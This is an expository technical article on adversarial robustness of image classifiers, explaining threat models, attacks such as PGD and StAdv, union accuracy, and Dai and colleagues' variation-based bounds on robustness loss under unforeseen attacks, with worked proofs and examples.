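# Variation regularization and bounds on robustness loss when the attack changes

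## Adversarial training and attacks it was not trained on

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research uses image classifiers, which are highly vulnerable after ordinary training. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) gave an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 95.09% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 8.94% against an attacker with a budget of 2/255 (pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255) and to 0% at 8/255.

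The usual defence is adversarial training, which teaches the model to give the right answer on inputs altered by an attack. This protects the model against the kind of attack used in training, but often gives very little protection against other kinds. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) derived a bound on how much robustness a model loses when the attack changes, and used it to build a training penalty called variation regularization. Both the bound and the penalty start from a precise definition of what the attacker may do.

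### Threat models and adversarial risk

A threat model assigns to each input x a neighbourhood N(x), the set of inputs that the attacker may produce from x. One simple threat model allows any image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 8/255. In the 2022 definition, N(x) always contains x itself, so the attacker may leave an input unchanged, and accuracy under attack can never exceed accuracy on the original inputs.

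Strictly speaking, an attack is an algorithm that searches N(x) for a damaging input. Researchers often use one name for both the algorithm and the set it searches, which causes little confusion until two groups run the same named attack with different limits.

Let f be the model, y the correct label, and "loss" a function that grows as the model's output gets further from y. The expected adversarial risk, or adversarial loss, of f under N is

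L_N(f) = E [ max over x′ in N(x) of loss(f(x′), y) ],

where E averages over pairs (x, y) from the data distribution. In words: take each input, find the worst thing the attacker could turn it into, record the loss there, and average. Nobody has the full distribution, so in practice one averages over a finite data set and gets the empirical adversarial risk.

### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

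Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this quantity the training objective. Training minimizes a loss that the attacker tries to maximize, which gives two nested problems. For each batch of training images, an attack first searches for the altered version of each image that gives the current network the highest loss. The training step then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on those altered images.

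For the inner search they used projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a point in N(x), often a random one, and repeats the update

x_(t+1) = Π [ x_t + α · sign(∇ loss(f(x_t), y)) ].

For each pixel, the gradient ∇ gives the direction of change that raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a step α in that direction, and the projection Π returns the result to N(x) if the step has left it. The step uses only the sign of the gradient, which suits a separate limit on each pixel; other limits require a different step. PGD needs gradients, so it assumes an attacker with full access to the network.

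PGD is not guaranteed to find the perturbation with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. An attack that misses the worst input makes the model look more robust than it is, so accuracy measured under any attack is an upper bound on the true accuracy under the worst attack. For the two most common threat models, evaluators now tend to use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks (two variants of PGD, plus FAB-T and Square) that scores a model by the worst result.

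### The attacks that recur

In the oldest threat models, the attacker adds a separate number to each pixel value, within a limit on the size of the whole change. An ℓ∞ ball limits the largest change to any pixel value, and the usual radius is 8/255. An ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares), and the usual radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many.

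StAdv, the attack introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), moves pixels instead of changing their colours directly. Each pixel of the altered image takes its value from a slightly displaced spot in the original, blending the four nearest pixels if the spot falls between them. The attack searches for displacements that cause an error, with a penalty when neighbouring pixels move differently, so the image bends smoothly. An ℓ2 ball covers such changes badly because a photograph shifted by one pixel looks the same to a person but has a large ℓ2 distance from the original.

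In the 2018 StAdv paper, 0.05 is the weight on the smoothness penalty, and the attack sets no hard limit on displacement. But *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.05 as the original bound. Two StAdv figures may therefore refer to different sets of images unless the code and its limit match.

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced Recolor, also called ReColorAdv. The attack applies a single colour mapping to the whole image, so if one red pixel turns light red, every pixel of that same red does too. It limits how far any colour may move and penalizes mappings that move similar colours in different directions. Because the change is uniform, it can be larger than pixel-by-pixel noise before a viewer notices.

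Perceptual attacks are meant to cover any change a person would not notice. They measure distance with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which passes two images through a neural network, normalizes the internal activations at each layer, and takes the ℓ2 distance between the results. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) defined a threat model as all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original and wrote two attacks for it. Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) adapts PGD's step and projection to LPIPS. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) adds a penalty for exceeding the distance limit and adjusts the penalty until the image is within the limit. In their study with human raters, LPIPS agreed well with people's judgements across seven kinds of alteration.

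ImageNet-UA tests models against attacks they were not trained on. Its eight core attacks are Gabor, Snow, Pixel, JPEG, Elastic, Wood, Glitch and Kaleidoscope, each named for the pattern or distortion it introduces. Each attack comes in graded strengths.

Besides CIFAR-10, papers throughout this literature use CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the much larger photograph collection ImageNet.

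### Source and target, foreseen and unforeseen

The defender trains on a source threat model S. The attacker uses a target threat model T at test time, and the defender does not know T during training. How much the defender can infer about T from S depends on which set contains the other.

If T is a subset of S, the attacker can do nothing that the attack used in training could not. Dai and colleagues call this the foreseen case. A maximum over a smaller set cannot be larger, so L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f) for every model f, and a low source loss guarantees a low target loss. Consistent with this, Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 model trained at a budget of 8/255 had 43.10% accuracy at that budget and 80.27% at 1/255. The bound does not guarantee that the model is the best one for the weaker attack, and a model trained at 1/255 reached 86.80% at that budget.

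In the unforeseen case, T strictly contains S, so L_T(f) ≥ L_S(f). The difference between these losses is the threat-model generalization gap, and the definitions alone do not bound it. The 2022 bound limits the gap using variation, a measure of how far an attack can move the model's internal features.

Real threat models often overlap without either containing the other, as with an ℓ2 ball and the images StAdv can reach. Dai and colleagues (2022) required the target threat model to contain the source, so in their experiments they used the union of the source and the new threat model as the target, and a model had to withstand both. The 2025 paper drops this requirement and reports accuracy under each attack separately. For the same model and attack settings, accuracy on the union can't be higher than accuracy under either attack alone.

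Other authors use "unforeseen" more loosely, for any attack absent from training. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, report that a model trained on LPIPS attacks kept 32.5% accuracy on ImageNet-100, another ImageNet subset, against the union of five attacks absent from its training, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. But the 2022 paper points out that the LPIPS threat model already contains a large portion of those five attacks. Evaluating a claim of robustness to unforeseen attacks therefore requires checking how much of T was already inside S.

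### Clean, source and union accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Source accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attacks from the source threat model. Union accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every attack in a stated set, so a single successful attack is enough to lose the image. Take three test images and a model trained on ℓ2 attacks:

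| Image | No attack | ℓ2 attack | StAdv | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Ship | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Truck | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | 100% | 67% | 67% | 33% |

Clean accuracy is 100% and source accuracy is 67%. Union accuracy is 33%, lower than the accuracy under either attack alone, because the two attacks succeed on different images. The average accuracy over the two attacks is 67%, even though an attacker who can choose between them defeats the model on two images out of three. Adding an attack to the set can lower union accuracy but never raise it, so union accuracy never exceeds the lowest single-attack accuracy. A union figure is therefore hard to interpret without the list of attacks and their radii.

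### How much robustness a change of attack costs

In 2022 Dai and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5. It had 88.49% clean accuracy and 66.65% source accuracy. When they added StAdv to the source attack, accuracy fell to 0.76%. The table gives their results for this model and five others, all ResNet-18s trained without the penalty. The last column adds StAdv, Recolor, ℓ2 attacks of radius 1 and ℓ∞ attacks of radius 12/255 together.

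| Data set and source | Clean | Source | Source + StAdv | Source + Recolor | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.76% | 66.52% | 0.33% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 82.83% | 47.47% | 4.38% | 47.47% | 2.48% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 60.92% | 36.01% | 1.80% | 34.87% | 0.40% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 54.94% | 22.74% | 3.99% | 22.71% | 2.42% |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 88.94% | 84.99% | 1.27% | 72.15% | 0.00% |
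| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 80.56% | 49.63% | 34.27% | 49.63% | 25.68% |

The loss of accuracy varies widely across attacks and models. StAdv reduces five of the six models to nearly zero accuracy, but the ImageNette model trained on ℓ∞ attacks loses only about 15 points. On the two CIFAR datasets, Recolor causes almost no errors that the source attack had not already caused. Source accuracy does not reliably predict these losses, since the model with the highest source accuracy in the table, 84.99%, falls to zero.

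The 2025 paper found the same failure in a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks. The network had 69.7% source accuracy, 2.08% accuracy under StAdv alone, and 1.24% union accuracy over ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and Recolor. Its accuracy under Recolor alone was 44.94%, compared with 66.52% under source and Recolor together in the 2022 paper. Both papers report using Recolor's original bounds. The networks differ, and the attack code may too, but attacks with the same name can in any case differ in strength.

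Transfer to the ImageNet-UA attacks was just as uneven. A second ℓ2-trained WideResNet in the 2025 paper had 80.30% accuracy under Glitch, higher than under the source attack, but 24.59% under Snow and 14.99% under Pixel. Its union accuracy over all twelve attacks that Dai and colleagues tried was 0.10%.

Accuracy can fall even when the type of attack stays the same and only its budget grows. Hou and Liu tested this case, in which the larger target attack sets strictly contain the source set. Their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, trained at 1/255, had 86.80% accuracy at that budget, 51.01% at 4/255 and 20.50% at 8/255. They measured this with 20-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the true accuracies may be lower.

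Training on several attacks at once improves robustness across them but takes much longer. In the 2025 experiments, training a CIFAR-10 model on the worst of four attacks for each image raised union accuracy over those four to 37.44%, but took about 61 hours, compared with under nine for ℓ2 training alone. Very different kinds of attack can also require conflicting changes to a model. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, used several published methods to train models on CIFAR-100 against ℓp and colour attacks jointly. One method, RAMP, kept 25.5% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack and 2.9% under a colour attack called ACE, while another, MNG, kept 4.7% and 30.3%. Joint training also covers only the attacks that the defender already knows about.

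## Bounding the loss of robustness by feature variation

During training, a defender can measure a model's loss under the source attack on the data at hand. In use, what matters is the expected loss on new inputs under the target attack. In 2022 Dai and colleagues split the difference between these into two gaps. With L̂_S(f) for the measured source loss,

L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [ L_T(f) − L_S(f) ] + [ L_S(f) − L̂_S(f) ].

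The first bracket is the threat-model generalization gap. The second is the sample generalization gap, which comes from measuring on a finite sample instead of the data distribution. Earlier work bounded the sample gap. That bound is enough in the foreseen case, because the threat-model gap is never positive there, but it is not enough in the unforeseen case.

A defender can estimate the sample gap by comparing source loss on training and held-out data, but cannot estimate the threat-model gap this way.

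### Unforeseen adversarial generalizability

A learning algorithm takes the source threat model S and a random sample of m labelled examples, and returns a model f. Because f depends on the sample, a guarantee about the algorithm has to allow for unlucky samples. The 2022 definitions do this with a failure probability δ.

An algorithm has robust sample generalizability on S, with allowance ε₁, if for every data distribution

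P[ L_S(f) ≤ L̂_S(f) + ε₁(m) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

It has threat-model generalizability to a target T, with allowance ε₂, if for every data distribution

P[ L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f) + ε₂(T, m) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Unforeseen adversarial generalizability, with allowance ε, requires robust sample generalizability on S, threat-model generalizability to every T, and

ε₁(m) + ε₂(T, m) ≤ ε(T, m).

For nearly every training sample, the expected loss under a new attack exceeds the measured source loss by at most an amount that depends on the attack and the sample size. Each of the two probability statements can fail with probability δ, so for a given T both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

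The allowance ε₂ may be infinite, so any algorithm meets the threat-model condition for some ε₂. The definition is useful only when someone shows that the allowance is small for attacks that matter. Dai and colleagues want it to be small for imperceptible changes and expect it to be large, possibly infinite, for an attacker with no limits.

### Variation

To find a finite ε₂, Dai and colleagues divide the model into a feature extractor h, which turns an input into a vector of features, and a top classifier g, which turns the features into class scores. The whole model is f = g∘h. The variation of h over a threat model N is

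V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

For a single input, the maximum is the diameter of the set of feature vectors that the attacker can reach. Variation is the average of that diameter over the data, and it depends on neither the label nor g.

The idea of variation comes from research on classifiers that must work on data from new domains. In *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) defined variation as the largest difference between a feature's distributions in two domains for the same class. The 2022 version instead compares altered copies of one input, so it can be used as a penalty during training.

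For example, let h(a, b) = (4a, 3b) be a linear feature extractor on pairs of numbers, and let N(x) be the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around x. Two points in this ball are at most 1 apart. Since h stretches the first coordinate most, the points with the most distant features are (a + 0.5, b) and (a − 0.5, b), whose features are 4 apart. This distance is the same for every input, so V(h, N) = 4. Doubling the radius to 1 doubles the variation to 8.

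The same argument works for any linear extractor h(x) = Wx + c. Its variation over an ℓ2 ball of radius ε is 2ε·σ_max(W), where σ_max(W) is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector.

The variation changes with the threat model. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 is a square whose opposite corners differ by (1, 1). Their features differ by (4, 3), so the variation is 5. For ℓ∞ balls in n dimensions, Dai and colleagues prove the upper bound 2ε·√n·σ_max(W), which here gives 5.66. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so √n is about 55. Neural networks have no such formula, so one has to search for the two most distant feature vectors.

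### The bound and its proof

The proof uses two Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant c if its output never moves more than c times as far as its input. The constant ρ applies to the loss: for any two output vectors u and v,

|loss(u, y) − loss(v, y)| ≤ ρ ‖u − v‖₂.

The constant σ_G applies to the top classifier: every g in the permitted class G satisfies ‖g(u) − g(v)‖₂ ≤ σ_G ‖u − v‖₂. If T contains S, then every model f = g∘h satisfies

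L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ_G · V(h, T).

This is Theorem 4.2 of the 2022 paper. The proof starts from the definition of adversarial loss:

(1) L_T(f) − L_S(f) = E [ max over x₁ in T(x) of loss(f(x₁), y) − max over x₂ in S(x) of loss(f(x₂), y) ].

The subtracted term is the highest loss anywhere in S(x). Subtracting the loss at any other point of S(x) leaves a result at least as large, so

(2) L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ E [ max over x₁ in T(x), x₂ in S(x) of ( loss(f(x₁), y) − loss(f(x₂), y) ) ].

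The Lipschitz constant of the loss turns a difference in loss into a distance between outputs:

(3) L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · E [ max over x₁ in T(x), x₂ in S(x) of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₂ ].

Since f(x) = g(h(x)), the Lipschitz constant of g turns that into a distance between features:

(4) L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ_G · E [ max over x₁ in T(x), x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

Finally, S(x) lies inside T(x). Letting x₂ range over all of T(x) can therefore only raise the maximum:

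(5) L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ_G · E [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ] = ρ · σ_G · V(h, T).

Only line 5 uses the assumption that T contains S. Line 4 holds for any two threat models, and Dai and colleagues' 2025 bound requires no assumption about how the two sets are related.

The inequality is deterministic, but the model it applies to depends on the random training sample. An algorithm that returns a model with V(h, T) ≤ v with probability at least 1 − δ generalizes to T with allowance ε₂ = ρ·σ_G·v.

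The defender still cannot compute V(h, T) without knowing T, so the 2022 method uses an expansion function, which bounds target variation by source variation for every model in a class.

### The constants for cross-entropy and the top classifier

The usual classification loss is cross-entropy. For logits z (the class scores before they become probabilities) and correct class y, it is

loss(z, y) = −z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k).

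The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Differentiating the loss with respect to each logit gives p_k for a wrong class and p_y − 1 for the correct one. The squared length of the gradient is therefore

(1 − p_y)² + Σ_{k≠y} p_k² ≤ (1 − p_y)² + (Σ_{k≠y} p_k)² = 2(1 − p_y)² ≤ 2.

The length of the gradient is the steepest slope of the loss at each point, so moving the logits a distance r changes the loss by at most √2·r, which gives ρ = √2. No smaller constant works everywhere, because the slope approaches √2 when the network puts nearly all its probability on a single wrong class. Where the network gives the correct class 90% probability, the slope is at most 0.14.

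*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) has a short proof of the same constant. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) extends it to logit distances in any ℓp norm, where the constant is 2^(1−1/p). For the ℓ∞ norm this gives 2, which agrees with *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022).

These constants apply only when the model outputs logits. Nern and colleagues point out that cross-entropy is not Lipschitz in the probabilities, because the slope of the logarithm grows without limit near zero. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) gives a different constant, 1/2. It limits how far the probabilities move when the logits move, and it cannot replace √2 in the bound.

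For a linear top classifier, σ_G is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches a vector. In most of the 2022 experiments, h was the whole network and g was the identity function, so σ_G = 1, the features are the logits, and the bound becomes √2·V(h, T).

The bound also gives a minimum for the variation. An ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 from 2022 had a cross-entropy of 0.64 under the source attack and 12.26 under StAdv. If those measurements are exact, the variation of its logits over the two threat models together was at least (12.26 − 0.64)/√2, or about 8.2. That is more than ten times the 0.78 that Dai and colleagues measured over the source threat model alone.

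Bounding accuracy takes a further step, because the error rate counts each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0, so it jumps at the decision boundary and has no Lipschitz constant. But a misclassified input has p_y ≤ 1/2, and so a cross-entropy of at least log 2, about 0.69. The error rate under T is therefore at most L_T(f)/0.69. This conversion is weak. For the same ResNet-18, a source loss of 0.64 with no gap would guarantee only an error rate below about 92%.

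### How loose the bound is

When S = T, the threat-model gap is zero by definition, so the bound is ρ·σ_G·V(h, S). This is positive unless the attack leaves the features of almost every input unchanged.

The linear extractor from above shows how much slack there can be when S and T differ. Let its two features be the logits of two classes, and the data a single input, (1, 0), which belongs to the first class. The source attack has ℓ2 radius 0.5 and the target attack ℓ2 radius 1. The model is correct when the margin 4a − 3b is positive. The margin is 4 on the clean input, and an ℓ2 attack can lower it by 5 times the attack's radius, since the vector (4, −3) has length 5. The source attack can therefore reduce the margin to 1.5, and the target attack can reduce it to −1, which is an error.

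With two classes, cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−margin)). That gives a source loss of 0.20, a target loss of 1.31 and a gap of 1.11. The variation over T is 8, so the bound is 8√2, or 11.3, about ten times the real gap.

Several steps of the proof loosen the bound. Line 2 pairs the highest-loss point of T(x) with the lowest-loss point of S(x), although the source loss comes from the highest-loss point of S(x). Line 5 then lets the second point move to the far side of T(x). Line 3 uses the steepest possible slope of the loss everywhere, and it includes feature movements that don't affect the loss. For example, adding the same number to every logit moves the features but changes no probability and no loss, so an attack that shifts all logits together can raise the variation without changing the model's answers.

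Nern and colleagues measured how loose a related bound is on real networks. Their bound limits the difference between clean and adversarial loss for a linear classifier on top of a pretrained network. They used one network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and another on ImageNet, and trained linear classifiers on each for three new tasks. The bound held in all six cases and was roughly 12 to 55 times the measured difference. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds "can be quite loose" and may predict unforeseen loss poorly.

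### A tighter bound using Hausdorff distance

V(h, T) does not depend on S. For a given model and target, the bound is the same whether the source threat model covers nearly all of T(x) or only the clean input, so it gives no indication of which targets are easy to reach from a given source. Dai and colleagues address this with a second bound, based on the directed Hausdorff distance. For two sets A and B and a distance d,

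H_d(A, B) = max over a in A of ( min over b in B of d(a, b) ).

In words, match each point of A to the nearest point of B, and take the longest of these distances. Measuring distance between features, d_h(x₁, x₂) = ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂, gives Theorem B.2:

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ_G · E [ H_{d_h}(T(x), S(x)) ].

The proof changes the second step. Let x₁ be the point of T(x) with the highest loss. The highest loss in S(x) is at least the loss at any point of S(x), so we can compare x₁ with the point of S(x) whose features are closest to its own. The Lipschitz constants bound the difference in loss in terms of this feature distance. Maximizing this distance over x₁ in T(x) then gives the Hausdorff distance.

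If S = T, every point matches itself and the bound is zero, as it should be. The theorem as printed assumes that T contains S, but the proof works without this assumption. If T lies inside S, the distance is again zero, which recovers the case where the attack was foreseen.

In the linear example, the attack can move the first logit from 4 to 8 within T, but only to 6 within S. This is the worst case, so the Hausdorff distance is 2 and the bound on the gap is 2√2, or 2.83. The variation bound is 11.3, and the actual gap is 1.11. More generally, for a linear extractor and ℓ2 balls of radius ε_S and ε_T around the same input, with ε_T > ε_S, the Hausdorff distance is σ_max(W)·(ε_T − ε_S), while the variation over T is 2·σ_max(W)·ε_T. If the target radius is 10% larger than the source radius, the variation bound is 22 times the Hausdorff bound.

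The Hausdorff bound is tighter but harder to train on. Variation over S is still meaningful when T is unknown, and the defender can lower it during training. Replacing T with S in the Hausdorff bound gives H(S(x), S(x)), which is zero for every model, so training cannot lower it. A defender could choose a stand-in for T, but would then face a harder search. Estimating variation involves moving two points to push their features apart, so both moves serve the same objective. The Hausdorff distance needs an inner search for the nearest point of S(x) at every candidate x₁. A poor inner search overestimates the distance and a poor outer search underestimates it, so the direction of the error is unclear.

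### A small gap can accompany a high loss

Both theorems limit the difference between two losses. To limit the target loss itself, one has to add the source loss back:

L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f) + ρ · σ_G · V(h, T).

Lower variation therefore helps only if it does not raise the source loss by as much as it lowers the rest of the bound.

If h is a constant classifier, no attack can change its output, so V(h, N) = 0 for every threat model and the gap is zero. But with ten equally common classes and equal logits, its accuracy is 10% under every attack, no better than guessing, and its cross-entropy is log 10, about 2.30. That loss is still lower than the 12.26 of the ResNet-18 above under StAdv. A rise in union accuracy from near zero to 10% on CIFAR-10 is therefore no evidence, by itself, that a model has learned robust features.

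Ye and colleagues guarded against useless features by pairing variation with informativeness, which measures how differently a feature is distributed in different classes. A constant feature has zero informativeness. They argued that the pairing is necessary because a feature can be stable across the training domains and still be noise that varies widely elsewhere. The 2022 definitions don't require informativeness. Variation regularization instead keeps the ordinary adversarial loss in the training objective, and a constant classifier has a high adversarial loss.

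Ye and colleagues also applied the principle when choosing among trained models, scoring each by its validation accuracy minus a multiple of its variation. On three benchmarks, this raised average accuracy on unseen domains by 0.63 to 1.66 percentage points compared with choosing by validation accuracy alone. To set the multiple, they used only models within ten points of the best validation accuracy, because some algorithms performed extremely badly under a very large penalty.

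### Lower variation through rescaling

Variation depends on the scale of the features, and a model can change that scale without changing its output. For example, dividing every feature by 100 and having the top classifier g first multiply its input by 100 leaves the function f unchanged, but makes V(h, T) 100 times smaller and the Lipschitz constant of g 100 times larger. Their product is the same, so the bound does not improve.

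A training procedure that penalizes variation but leaves g free could lower the penalty simply by shrinking the last hidden layer and enlarging the weights after it. The theorem excludes this because it fixes σ_G for the whole class of top classifiers. During training, the defender has to control σ_G, either by limiting the weights of g or by making g the identity.

Experiments by Nern and colleagues support limiting the weights. The norm of the linear classifier's weight matrix is a factor in their bound, as σ_G is here. They retrained the six classifiers with a penalty on those weights and left the pretrained networks, and so the features, unchanged. For the network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and applied to CIFAR-10, the weight norm fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the difference between clean and adversarial loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. The difference fell in five of the six cases and stayed the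 same in the sixth.

When g is the identity, σ_G is fixed at 1, but the logits can still be rescaled. Dividing all logits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the model makes the same prediction on every input, altered or not, but its variation and loss gap can fall sharply. The table shows this for the linear example.

| | Original logits | Logits divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
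| Variation over T | 8 | 0.8 |
| Variation bound on the gap | 11.3 | 1.13 |
| Hausdorff bound on the gap | 2.83 | 0.28 |
| Source loss | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Target loss | 1.31 | 0.74 |
| Loss gap | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Prediction under source attack | correct | correct |
| Prediction under target attack | wrong | wrong |

The gap falls by almost 90% and the target loss by more than 40%, but the target attack succeeds exactly as before. The source loss rises because the model is now less confident in a correct answer. The adversarial loss in the training objective therefore discourages this kind of shrinking, but a strong enough penalty on variation could outweigh it.

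Whether an attack succeeds depends on how far it moves the features relative to the margin. Nern and colleagues prove a sufficient condition of this kind for a linear classifier with weight rows W_k. A correct prediction on x survives every permitted change if, for each wrong class j, the features move no further than

( f(x)_y − f(x)_j ) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂.

When the features are the logits, the denominator is √2. In the linear example, the limit is 4/√2, or about 2.83. The source attack moves the logits by at most 2, so the prediction is safe. The target attack can move them by 4, so the condition gives no guarantee, and the attack succeeds. Dividing the logits by 10 divides both the movement and the limit by 10, so the comparison gives the same result.

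A smaller cross-entropy gap is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless accuracy under attack also improves. In 2022 Dai and colleagues reported that stronger regularization reduced the gap for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 targets, which smaller logits alone could explain. But the penalty also raised the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18's accuracy under the source attack and StAdv together from 0.76% to 34.40%. Rescaling the logits cannot account for that increase if the attacks searched equally well on both models.

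## Bounds that rest on other assumptions

The variation bound covers overlapping attacks such as ℓ2 and StAdv only if the target is their union. In 2025 Dai and colleagues proved a bound for any two attacks by adapting Nern and colleagues' theorem for a single attack.

### A bound for any two attacks

Nern and colleagues compared a model's loss under attack with its loss on unaltered inputs. Let h be a whole network, so that its outputs are logits. The displacement of h at x under a threat model N is the furthest the attacker can move the logits from their clean position:

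Δ_N(x) = max over x′ in N(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂.

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and M and has Lipschitz constant ρ in the logits. Draw n inputs independently from the data distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_N(h) − L(h) ≤ ρ · (1/n) Σ Δ_N(x_i) + M · √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where L(h) is the expected loss on unaltered inputs. The last term, the sampling term, allows for an unlucky sample. Nern and colleagues' own version measures displacement in the features before the last linear layer and multiplies the first term by a norm of that layer's weights.

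Theorem 3.1 of the 2025 paper extends this to two threat models, S and T. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_T(h) − L_S(h) ≤ ρ · (1/n) Σ [ Δ_T(x_i) + Δ_S(x_i) ] + M · √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The proof has three steps.

For each input x_i, let D_i be the highest loss in T(x_i) minus the highest loss in S(x_i). The expectation of D_i is L_T(h) − L_S(h). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent bounded values strays from its expectation, so the bound can replace the expectation of D_i with its sample average plus the sampling term.

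(2) Let x_i′ and x_i″ be the highest-loss points in T(x_i) and S(x_i). By the Lipschitz constant, D_i ≤ ρ ‖h(x_i′) − h(x_i″)‖₂.

(3) By the triangle inequality, the distance between h(x_i′) and h(x_i″) is at most the sum of their distances from the clean logits h(x_i), which is at most Δ_T(x_i) + Δ_S(x_i).

No step compares S with T, so the sets may overlap in any way. In the earlier example of the linear extractor h(a, b) = (4a, 3b) at the input (1, 0), suppose the source is an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and the target is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.4. Neither contains the other, since the corners of the ℓ∞ square lie outside the ℓ2 disc and the disc extends past the sides of the square. Each attack can displace the logits by up to 2, so the bound on the cross-entropy gap is √2·(2 + 2), or 5.66. (With only one input, there is nothing to sample.) The actual losses are 0.20 under the source attack and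 0.26 under the target attack, a gap of 0.06. The Hausdorff bound, which also works without containment, gives 0.32.

Corollary 3.2 uses the same right-hand side to bound L_{S∪T}(h) − L(h), where L_{S∪T}(h) is the loss when the attacker picks the worse of the two attacks for each input and L(h) is the clean loss. The proof first derives a tighter bound, in which each input contributes only the larger of its two displacements, and then loosens it by replacing the larger displacement with the sum of the two. In the example, the tighter bound is 2.83.

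### Checking the sampling term

The sampling term in step 1 should be twice as large as printed in the preprint of the 2025 paper. Hoeffding's inequality multiplies √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) by the width of the interval that contains each D_i. In Nern and colleagues' proof this width is M, because the attacker may leave the input unchanged and the loss under attack is therefore never below the clean loss. The preprint also uses M, but its D_i is a difference between two adversarial losses, either of which may be larger, so it can lie anywhere from −M to M and the width is 2M. For the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, with δ = 0.05 and M = 1, the correction raises the sampling term from 0.0136 to 0.027.

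The smaller figure fails in a simple case. Suppose each error counts as a loss of 1, each attack succeeds on half the images, and the two never succeed on the same image. Every D_i is then 1 or −1, and the average of 10,000 such values lies more than 0.0136 from its expectation in about 17% of samples, whereas δ allows only 5%.

The theorem is still correct as printed, because a small change repairs the proof. If every negative D_i is replaced with zero, the new values lie between 0 and M, so the width M is right. Their expectation is at least that of the old values, and each is still at most ρ times the sum of the displacements, because that bound cannot be negative. The theorem needs Hoeffding's inequality in only one direction, so log(1/δ) can replace log(2/δ), which lowers the term to 0.0122. The doubled figure matters to someone who measures the loss difference itself on a sample and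 wants a two-sided margin of error. For Corollary 3.2, the printed proof already has the right width, provided the attacker may leave the input unchanged.

### Losses and models that qualify

The theorem needs a loss that is both bounded and Lipschitz. Dai and colleagues note that cross-entropy is unbounded and that the 0-1 loss, which counts errors, is bounded. But the 0-1 loss is not Lipschitz, so it doesn't meet both conditions either.

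A ramp loss meets both. Let m be the margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and choose a width γ > 0. The loss is

min( 1, max( 0, 1 − m/γ ) ).

The ramp loss is 0 when the margin is at least γ, 1 when the model is wrong, and linear in between. Moving the logits a distance r changes the margin by at most √2·r, so the loss has Lipschitz constant √2/γ with respect to the logits. The ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so an upper bound on its average is also an upper bound on the error rate.

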